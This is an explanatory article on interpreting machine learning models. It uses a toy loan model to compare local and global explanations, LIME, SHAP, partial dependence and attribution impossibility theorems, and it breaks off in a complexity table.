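# Local and global explanation of machine learning models, and what a person needs to simulate one

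## What is there to understand about a model?

In machine learning, a procedure fits a computer program, called a model, to examples that a person supplies, so nobody has to write out the program's rules. The model can be accurate even if no one, including its makers, can say why it gave a particular answer. Research on interpretability (some authors say explainability) tries to make models understandable, but what that requires depends on what a person wants to understand. An applicant whom a bank has turned down for a loan wants to know about one decision. A regulator may care how the bank's model treats applicants in general, and an engineer may care about the procedure that produced it. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs.

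A *model*, in this field, is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Practitioners call the output a *prediction* even where nothing lies in the future: the verdict "spam" on an email is a prediction. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a *feature* as an input variable, such as the size of a house in a model of house prices. A linear model, one of the simplest kinds, gives each feature a weight and computes

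y′ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the values of the features, the w's are the weights and b is a constant, the bias. The weights and the bias are the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training sets. *Training* usually runs over past examples for which someone has recorded the right answer. It measures how far the model's predictions fall from those answers and adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap. *Hyperparameters* are settings that a person, or an automatic tuning service, chooses before or around training: how large each adjustment should be, for instance, or how strongly to penalise large weights. A linear model with twenty features has twenty-one parameters. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, with a further non-linear step after each, and can have billions.

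### A loan model with three features

Lenders have long had reasons to want models they can explain. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. FICO's features include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

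An imaginary lender can make do with less. Its model has three features, each a yes-or-no question: does the applicant have sufficient income, no missed payments, and long employment? The model approves the loan when at least two of the answers are "yes". With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the whole model is a sum with a threshold:

score = sufficient income + no missed payments + long employment

approve if the score is 2 or more; otherwise reject

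In the terms of the linear formula, each weight is 1 and the bias is 0. A decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of questions, can express the same rule:

- Sufficient income?
  - **Yes:** No missed payments?
    - **Yes:** approve
    - **No:** Long employment? If yes, approve; if no, reject
  - **No:** No missed payments?
    - **Yes:** Long employment? If yes, approve; if no, reject
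    - **No:** reject

The tree contains five questions and six endings, or leaves, but each applicant meets only two or three questions on the way from the first question (the root) to a leaf. The sum and the tree agree on all eight possible applicants, four of whom get the loan, so they are the same function. But the sum makes it plain that the three features count equally. This is hard to see in the tree, where income comes first and employment comes up only in some cases, although any of the three questions could have been the root.

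### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Lipton found that researchers meant several different things when they called a model interpretable. His main division is between transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else a person can learn from it. Transparency has three levels: the entire model, its components, and the algorithm that trained it.

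Lipton calls transparency at the level of the entire model *simulatability*. In the strictest sense, he writes, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which means they can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan model passes easily because it needs only two additions and a comparison. Experiments are needed to find out how much larger a model can get before people can no longer simulate it.

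*Decomposability* requires each component of a model, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, to have a meaning that a person can state. "Sufficient income" has such a meaning, and so does the weight of 1, since a "yes" here is worth one point. If the lender bought its data from a broker who labels the three columns only A, B and C, anyone could still compute the output, but nobody could say what the rule is about. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about trees that assign people to treatments: if a transformation has removed the variables' intuitive meaning, the tree's thresholds may mean nothing to the people who must use it, even if its structure is clear.

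The unlabelled columns also matter to a disagreement about how the levels relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long survey of the field, treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This holds only if simulatability is defined to require meaningful parts. Under Lipton's definition, a three-column model with anonymous inputs is simulatable but not decomposable.

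*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training algorithm rather than the finished model. For linear models, under suitable conditions, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution even on data nobody has seen yet; Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. We can't tell from the sum or the tree above whether a loan officer wrote it by hand or a training run over ten thousand old loans produced it. The term's meaning has drifted since 2016. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three names but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny. That is a property of the trained model, and Lipton's first two levels already cover most of it.

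Lipton used the taxonomy to argue that linear models, decision trees and rule lists are not interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in the current edition of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, is as strict, and would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very sparse regressions and very short trees, if for anything. But Google still describes most linear regression models as "highly interpretable", reasoning that one need only look at the weights.

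Weights can also mislead when read one at a time, because each depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. *Scope of Interpretability*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, describes a house-price model that already includes floor area. Such a model may put a negative weight on the number of rooms, because in some markets buyers prefer fewer and larger rooms in the same space. Someone who read that weight alone would conclude that adding a room to a house lowers its price. But the weight describes only how the predicted price changes with the number of rooms when every other feature stays fixed, which seldom happens in real houses.

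To match a neural network that works on nearly raw inputs, a linear model often needs heavily processed features. Its training is still well understood, but its parts lose their meaning. For this last point Lipton cites one study of clinical records, which he co-authored, so it is unclear how often this trade-off arises. His main claim doesn't depend on that study, because a single unreadable tree is enough to refute the idea that a model is readable just because it is a tree.

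### Post-hoc explanation and faithfulness

When a model is too large to be transparent, people turn to a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method or the model itself produces after training. It may be a sentence, a picture that highlights part of the input, or a comparison with similar cases, such as malignant tumours that the model treats as similar to the one in question. It need not show the actual computation. Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only in this sense, if at all, because people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. Post-hoc explanation appeals to a bank because it can keep its most accurate model and explain it afterwards.

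An explanation can sound right and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, how well it reflects what determined the model's output. For example, suppose a second program writes the bank's rejection letters after training on thousands of letters by human loan officers. Its letters would be plausible, but nothing in that training ties them to the loan model. If the model had come to rely on applicants' postcodes, the letters would still cite income. The paper discusses this arrangement, in which a text generator learns from human explanations, and finds no guarantee that its output is faithful. The worst case may be a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

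A person can check an explanation of the two-of-three rule against the rule itself. Nobody has a readable rule for a large neural network, so researchers rely on indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem of validation.

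Lipton does not treat the distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation as absolute. Some post-hoc methods are meant to show what individual parameters do, which is part of how the model works.

### Where local and global fit

The distinction between local and global applies across these levels. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) defines global interpretability as understanding the whole of a trained model, including every path to a decision, and local interpretability as understanding its result on one input and on small deviations from that input. Decision trees can offer either. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) notes that a person can understand the whole of a small tree and so has a global explanation of every prediction. A large tree may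 be too large to understand as a whole, but if it is not too deep, the features along one path from root to leaf still explain any single prediction. In the loan tree, an applicant with sufficient income and no missed payments is approved after two questions, and those two answers explain the decision without reference to the other branches.

Lipton discusses local explanations as one type of post-hoc method. His first level, simulatability, is harder to classify as local or global, and later authors disagree about it. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, equates it with what Molnar's textbook calls global, holistic interpretability. He equates decomposability with global interpretability "on a modular level", where a person understands the parts one at a time. Slack and colleagues count simulatability as local, and test it by having people run a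 model by hand on a single input.

Both readings have a basis in Lipton's text. Contemplating an entire model at once is global, while stepping through the calculation behind one prediction is local. The difference hardly matters for the loan model, but it matters a great deal for a big tree. A tree with 4,096 leaves can be only twelve questions deep, so a person who could never hold the whole tree in mind might follow one path in a minute. Lipton recognized this problem and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the computation needed for a single prediction. Much of the later disagreement is about which of the two an author means.

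The term "simulatability" also has a looser use, as a measure of explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it to mean the degree to which explanations help a person or program predict a model's outputs. That person or program may never see the model's parameters, let alone work through them.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Full simulation may be more than a person needs. Another test of intelligibility is whether a person can predict how a change to a feature, such as a small increase in its value, will change the model's output, and can reliably modify that response. Anyone who can simulate a model can make this prediction by running it twice, but a person may also be able to make it without being able to simulate the model. For example, a linear model might use thousands of possible words to judge whether a review is favourable. Few people would add up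 all the weights in a long review, but they can see from the weight on "dreadful" how deleting that word would change the total. By this standard, a very large linear model can be intelligible, provided that its features mean something, so the test gives linear models some of the credit for intelligibility that Lipton denied them.

The loan model passes both halves. A lender who wants a clean payment record to be enough on its own can set its weight to 2 and keep the threshold the same. But the first half also requires knowing the starting score, because although changing one "no" to a "yes" always adds one point, whether that changes the decision depends on the other two answers. An applicant with one "yes" goes from rejection to approval, while an applicant with none goes from zero to one and is still rejected. Somebody who knows the weights but not the starting score can therefore predict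 the change in the score but not the bank's decision. In the "what if" task that Slack and colleagues set, participants first work out the model's output for one input, which gives them the starting point, and then say what the output will be after a small change to that input.

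## How does explaining one decision differ from explaining the whole model?

A local explanation only has to be right about one input and inputs close to it, while a global explanation has to be right about every input. Both can therefore be correct about the same model and still seem to contradict each other, as with the loan model.

An applicant with three "yes" answers would still get the loan if any one of them changed to "no", because two are enough. A local explanation that considers only single changes would therefore show that income, payments and employment each make no difference. A second applicant has sufficient income and no missed payments but short employment. She would be refused if either "yes" changed to "no", while longer employment would change nothing, so income and payments matter to her decision and employment doesn't. Across all eight possible applicants, however,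 the three features matter equally. Each one decides the outcome exactly when the other two answers disagree, which happens for four of the eight applicants. Someone who mistook the second applicant's explanation for a description of the bank's policy would wrongly conclude that the bank ignores employment.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, define a local explanation of an input as a region around it together with a simple function that stands in for the model inside that region. The explanation's error is the share of inputs in the region on which the function and the model disagree. If the region contains only the original input, the error is zero for any model, because the function only has to repeat a single output, but the explanation is worthless. If the region includes every possible input, the function has to match the whole model and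 could be used in its place.

Local explanation relies on the hope that a complicated function is simple near a single input. *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of flats whose price does not rise linearly with size. Near a flat of 100 square metres, though, the effect of adding or removing ten may be close to linear. But an explanation that covers only a small region is hard for an outsider to check. An auditor who doesn't trust a bank's explanation needs other applicants who fall inside the region, and there may be hardly any when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in such cases an auditor who sees only decisions and their explanations can need a prohibitive number of them.

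### LIME, a local method step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It needs no access to the model's parameters, only the ability to run the model. For a program that classifies texts, it works as follows:

1. Describe the text in terms a person can read: a list of its words, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. The model itself may work on long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to anyone.
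2. Make altered copies of the text by deleting words at random, and run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, counting each copy according to its weight and allowing only a fixed number of words, K, to have a weight other than zero.
5. Read the weights of the linear model. A word with a positive weight pushed the model towards the class in question, and a word with a negative weight pushed it away.

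In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the model, G is the set of linear models, z is an altered copy and z′ is the same copy as a list of ones and zeros. L is the sum of the linear model's squared errors, weighted so that closer copies count more. D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as that distance grows. Ω is a complexity penalty, which for texts is infinite if the linear model g uses more than K words. No practical method solves this problem exactly, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

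"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Yet for one post LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A local explanation can therefore expose a fault in the whole model, but a sensible explanation of one post is no evidence that the model handles the next one sensibly.

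Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose workings they knew, logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any input. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that these models used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to small models, but they concede that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The readable description can also leave out what the model relies on. For example, if a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of highlighted patches can't explain why.

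The kernel width is a less obvious weakness. The loan model has so few inputs that the linear fit can use all eight applicants instead of a random sample, so the effect of the width is easy to calculate. The table shows the fitted weights for the applicant who lacks only long employment. The last column is for the applicant with three "yes" answers, whose three weights are always equal.

| Weight of the other applicants in the fit | Income | Payments | Employment | Each feature, applicant with three "yes" answers |
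|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only single changes count | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One ninth for each changed answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One quarter for each changed answer | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All eight count equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the top row, employment doesn't matter for the first applicant, and no feature matters for the second. In the bottom row, both applicants get the same global explanation. No row is the correct one, and someone given the weights without the width can't tell how local the explanation is.

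Choosing the width is harder with real data, because nobody can list all the inputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, say that tuning it is a particular problem when there are many features. They also cite Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), who found that the weight of an important feature can vanish when the user changes one setting. Two runs on the same input can also disagree, because LIME draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

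### Explaining every input at once

If a model is simple enough, the best global explanation is the model itself. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, illustrates this with generalized additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

An extended version adds terms for pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues trained one with 56 terms to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Its curve for age is low and flat for young patients and climbs quickly after 67. Its term for asthma lowers the predicted risk, which makes no medical sense. The researchers concluded that asthmatic patients had probably received prompt and aggressive treatment, so the model would badly underestimate the danger to an asthmatic who had not been treated that way. Anyone who reads the asthma term sees this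 problem at once, but someone reading local explanations would first have to come across an asthmatic patient. A doctor can correct the problem for every patient by setting the term to zero. Even so, people read such a model one term at a time. According to *Scope of Interpretability*, probably no one can picture even a linear model with five features as a whole.

When a model is too complicated to read, one can train a simple model, called a *global surrogate*, to imitate it, using the complicated model's outputs in place of the right answers. LIME does the same thing within a neighbourhood. One judges a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original on the inputs the original will receive. This is Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's measure with the region extended to all of those inputs.

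Suppose someone explains the loan model with the rule "approve if income is sufficient". The rule agrees with the model on six of the eight possible applicants. It fails for the applicant who has sufficient income and nothing else, and for the one who has everything except income. If such applicants are rare, the rule may agree with the model 99% of the time and still be wrong about every one of them. A good surrogate can therefore explain individual decisions poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a method that first approximates the model globally and then explains single predictions from the approximation. The global method recovered few of the features that their test models used, probably because a model with so many features is hard to approximate everywhere.

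*Partial dependence* curves, which Friedman introduced in 2001, have a more modest aim, the average effect of one feature. To draw the curve for income, one takes all the applicants in the data, gives every one of them the same income v, runs the model and averages the outputs, then repeats this for other values of v:

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, the other features of applicant i)

The model approves a quarter of the eight loan applicants if all have insufficient income, and three quarters if all have sufficient income. The partial dependence curves for payments and employment are identical to the one for income, correctly showing that the features count equally. But no single applicant's output moves from 0.25 to 0.75. Sufficient income turns a rejection into an approval for half of the combinations of the other two answers, and changes nothing for the other half. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega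 (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, recommend also looking at individual conditional expectation plots, which show this split because they keep a separate line for each applicant.

Carrillo and colleagues also warn about correlated features. Giving everyone the same income while leaving the rest of each record unchanged creates records that almost no real applicant would have, such as a very high income with a tiny tax bill. The curve then averages in predictions for these records, although nobody has tested the model on records like them.

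### Do local explanations add up to a global one?

Carrillo and colleagues think a person can start with explanations of single predictions, move on to groups of them, and end with the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to do this with a limited number of explanations. Their procedure, *submodular pick*, scores each word by the square root of its total weight across all the explanations. It then selects explanations one at a time, always adding the one whose words not yet covered have the highest total score. A reader willing to read ten explanations therefore gets ten varied ones rather than ten about the word "Posting". However, words that matter in only a few texts score low and may never appear.

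Most practitioners average instead, and the local method they usually average is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players. The players are the features, and the payment is the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. The share of feature j is

φⱼ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

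where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest take values from the data. Each difference in the sum is therefore the effect of adding the actual value of feature j to what S already fixes.

If the eight loan applicants are equally common, the average output is 0.5. For the applicant with three "yes" answers, SHAP gives each feature 1/6. For the applicant who lacks only long employment, it gives 1/3 each to income and payments and −1/6 to employment. Both sets of shares add up to 0.5, the difference between an approval and the average output. To get a global score for each feature, practitioners average the absolute values of its shares over all the inputs. Each feature here scores 0.25, and equal scores are correct because the model uses all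 three features in the same way.

In other models, averages can hide a feature's effects. Suppose that, in a larger loan model, a longer repayment period adds 0.2 to the score of half the applicants and subtracts 0.2 from the score of the other half. The average effect is zero, and the partial dependence curve is flat. Averaging the sizes of the effects, ignoring their signs, gives 0.2, which shows that the feature matters but hides that it helps some people and harms others. Both methods also hide a strong effect on a small group. If a past bankruptcy subtracts 0.5 from the scores of only 20 applicants in a thousand, the size of its average effect is 0.5 × 20/1,000 = 0.01, so it ranks below a feature that shifts everyone's score by a trivial 0.02.

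In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, then ranked its features by several summaries of their SHAP values. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range (highest minus lowest), because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gain) but were in the top three for 34%.

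The researchers had first interviewed ten developers with experience of interpretability tools. All ten used rankings by the mean in their work, and some already knew that such rankings miss features that are rare but powerful. Seven of them came back and described a model twice, first with the usual ranking and then with four different rankings side by side. Five used disagreements between the rankings to decide what to investigate. One of them examined blood pressure in a medical dataset and found patients with a diastolic reading below 20, almost certainly an error in the data. The participants also became less sure that they understood the model, which the researchers had hoped for, and worried about the extra time. Seven interviews are too few to establish how common such reactions are, and everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt may have come from having more to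 look at. The study also didn't measure whether anyone's understanding of the model became more accurate. The practice has continued despite the warning. *φ-Table* (2025) still describes a ranking by size as the common format, with no summary of an effect's direction, uncertainty or stability.

A feature whose average SHAP value is exactly zero can still affect a model's output, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They construct a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring, although the model's output varies with that feature. This is possible because SHAP mixes the values of different inputs and so runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, and the model's behaviour there can cancel out its behaviour on the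 ring. Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, so that the unusual combinations count too. They prove that a feature with a small average on the shuffled data has little influence on the predictions, and that the user can discard it.

SHAP is also less local than its reputation suggests, because it depends on distant inputs. For example, a bank might judge existing customers only on their payment record and new customers only on their employment. If an existing customer has a clean record and long employment, and every combination of answers is equally common, SHAP gives 0.375 to her payment record, 0.125 to her employment and zero to her being an existing customer. Yet the bank never looked at her employment, and her status as an existing customer determined which rule applied. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this result for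 models that apply different linear rules in different regions, a class that includes many neural networks, and they report that LIME has the same fault. *VARSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that SHAP values may reflect a feature's average effect and so mislead about patients who respond differently from most people.

Amoukou and Brunel propose a method between local and global explanation. It groups inputs for which the same features matter, uses a global method to measure feature importance within each group, and gives every input in a group the same result. In the example, existing and new customers would form two groups, each with a simple and correct explanation. The method needs to find the right groups, which is easy here but may not be in a model with hundreds of features.

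### The impossibility theorems

SHAP's answer for the applicant with three "yes" answers contains a trap. Each feature has a positive share, so it is tempting to conclude that the loss of one "yes" would hurt her, and it wouldn't. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the trap is a general one. Their subject is feature attribution, the family of methods that give each feature a number for its part in one prediction, and in particular the methods with two properties:

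- *Completeness:* the numbers for all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, the baseline.
- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients is a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a comparison input to the actual one. Many people regard the two properties as a sign of a good method.

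The theorem has two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this second condition.

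A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it scores applicants by income alone and gives one applicant 0.6. By completeness, the attribution to income must be 0.6 minus the average score over the baseline. If the average is also 0.6, the attribution is zero. The score could still rise steeply with income around this applicant, fall steeply or stay level, because changing the scores of people with very different incomes can bring the average to 0.6 in each case. Changing those scores can also produce any other attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

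Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone who runs a statistical test. The user wants to decide between two accounts of the model near an input, say that more income raises the score or that it lowers it, and sees only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for every such test

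specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature has no effect. This matters to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change, and to a hospital that wants to know whether its model relies on a watermark in the X-rays. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a published analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values (which SHAP computes) close to zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results.

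Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether the problem arises outside the worst case. For a simple family of random polynomials, they calculate that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether attributions revealed the effect of moderate changes to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes at the input itself, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on the images. These networks were small, so the experiments don't settle what happens in larger ones, but they show that ordinary training doesn't remove the problem.

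The theorem has several exceptions. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For sufficiently small changes the gradient is reliable, because it depends only on how the model behaves very close to the input. A user who can run the model can also try the change directly. For models whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out, with no false alarms and a success rate above 90%, whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. The loan model is also an exception, because its features take only two values and eight runs show its output for every possible input.

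In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) respond by questioning the properties themselves. They find it too restrictive to require both completeness and that features with no influence on the model get zero. If linearity is also required, every qualifying method gives roughly the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline when the model is smooth, with an error that depends on how curved the model is. They keep only linearity and build attributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. One version gives each feature the height of its partial dependence curve at the input's value, which turns a global method into a local one. The theorem doesn't apply to such methods because they give up completeness, but that doesn't guarantee that they work. For example, the height of a curve at one point doesn't show whether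 the curve is rising or falling there.

According to a newer theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose a bank's data contain both monthly and yearly income. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking would have to change from one model to the other, so it would not be stable. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the paper's four-line proof. The suggested remedy is to average the attributions over many trained models, but that average describes the whole collection rather than the single model used to assess an applicant.

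None of this makes the attributions false. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare explanations to summary statistics. They say that a SHAP value, like a mean or a correlation, is a correct answer to some question, and the difficulty is knowing which one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) therefore offer a ten-item checklist of the assumptions a study should report along with its attributions.

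In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, latest version November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues give the most general result so far, which also bears on whether local explanations can be combined to explain the whole model. They start from what a user already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree. The prediction for one input rules out some trees. The explanation is *informative* if it further narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs. For trees of unlimited depth, they prove that SHAP is not informative. A deep tree can isolate a tiny region around each of the other inputs and change its prediction there without affecting the SHAP values for the first input. Gradients fail in the same way for differentiable functions. The result holds for any finite number of explanations, so a user who collects a thousand still can't rule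 out any pattern of predictions on new inputs that the thousand predictions alone would have allowed.

The standard is strict because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what a user might infer as probable from many explanations, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for debugging a program or exploring data. Some explanations are informative even for very deep trees. One is a rule that fixes the output throughout its region, without exceptions. Another is the nearest input with a different outcome, if it really is the nearest, which the usual search methods don't guarantee. SHAP also becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A bank could state that limit in its letters to applicants, but the limit is a fact about the whole model and isn't part of any explanation of a single decision.

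## Is one decision easier to explain than a whole model?

Whether one decision is easier to explain than a whole model can depend on the type of model. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared how much computation it takes to find each explanation, using kinds of explanation that are either correct or incorrect. For the kind they studied most closely, explaining a single decision takes less computation in a linear model, but explaining the whole model takes less in a decision tree or a neural network. One might expect the single decision to take less in every case, because a local explanation has to be right about much less.

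### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

That explanation is a set of features that settles the output. For an input x, a set S of features is a *local sufficient reason* if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take:

for every z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)

Here f is the model, and "x on S, z elsewhere" is an input that takes its values for the features in S from x and its other values from z. A *global sufficient reason* is a set that settles the output for every input:

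for every x and every z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x)

In the loan model, an applicant with three "yes" answers has three minimal local sufficient reasons: income and payments, income and employment, and payments and employment. Any of these pairs is enough to get the loan, but no single answer is. None of the pairs is a global sufficient reason, because for some applicants the two answers disagree and the decision depends on the third. The only global sufficient reason contains all three features.

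A *contrastive reason* is a set of features whose values can be changed to change the output. For the applicant with three "yes" answers, every pair of features is contrastive, but no single feature is. For the applicant who lacks only long employment, income and payments are each contrastive alone. A set is sufficient exactly when the set of features outside it is not contrastive.

A local sufficient reason is also a rule without exceptions, which Günther and colleagues found informative even for very deep trees.

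### Many local reasons, one global reason

Suppose a bank asks 20 yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with at least ten "yes" answers. If an applicant answers "yes" to everything, any ten of her answers are enough to guarantee the loan, but nine are not. Each set of ten is therefore a minimal reason for her approval, and there are 184,756 such sets. They are all the same length, and the definition gives the bank no basis for choosing one to put in its letter. Bassan and colleagues use this kind of rule to prove that the number of minimal local reasons can grow roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features.

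A simple way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and remove them one at a time, as long as the rest still settle the output. For a single decision, the result depends on the order. With the three-"yes" applicant, removing employment first leaves income and payments, while removing income first leaves payments and employment. For the whole model, every order leads to the same set, because there is only one minimal global sufficient reason. A short argument shows why:

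1. Call a feature pivotal if, for at least one input, changing that feature alone changes the output.
2. A global sufficient reason must contain every pivotal feature, since any that it left out could still change the output for some input.
3. The pivotal features are also enough. Suppose that changing several other features together changed the output for some input. Make those changes one at a time. At some step the output changes, and since that step alters only one feature, that feature is pivotal after all.

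The minimal global reason is therefore the set of pivotal features. Every feature outside it is redundant for every decision.

The argument assumes that every combination of values is a possible input. If a bank's data contain both monthly and yearly income, and only records where the two agree count as inputs, then either column can replace the other, so there are two minimal global reasons.

Bassan and colleagues also prove a duality between local and global explanations. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. A global sufficient reason must be a hitting set for the local contrastive reasons of all inputs. If it contained no feature from one of them, changing only features outside the global reason could change that input's output. The smallest hitting set is the smallest global sufficient reason. In the loan model, each feature is contrastive by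 itself for some applicant, so the hitting set must contain all three.

The duality also holds with sufficient and contrastive reasons swapped. A smallest set that contains at least one feature from every local sufficient reason is a smallest global contrastive reason, a set of features that someone could alter to change any decision. In the loan model, any two features form such a set, so global contrastive reasons need not be unique.

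The paper illustrates hitting sets with a hypothetical model whose contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and gives {2, 4} as the answer. No actual model could have exactly these contrastive reasons, because {1, 4} also hits all three. The model would then have two minimal global reasons, which contradicts the uniqueness theorem.

### The cost of finding the smallest reason

Many researchers assume that shorter reasons are better, so the central question is whether a model has a sufficient reason with at most k features. Complexity theory sorts such problems by how the work grows with their size in the worst case:

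- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.
- *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, however hard the proof is to find.
- *coNP* contains those in which every "no" has such a proof, for example a single counterexample.
- *Σ₂ᴾ* contains problems that ask whether some candidate survives every possible counterexample.
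- *Π₂ᴾ* contains problems that ask whether every candidate has a counterexample.
- *#P* contains problems that ask how many solutions there are.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it is as hard as anything in the class. Nearly all researchers believe that complete problems for the classes above P have no method that is fast in every case, and that Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ are harder than NP and coNP. On these assumptions, the smallest sufficient reason costs the following:

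| Model | One decision | Whole model | Less work for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a threshold | P | coNP-complete | One decision |
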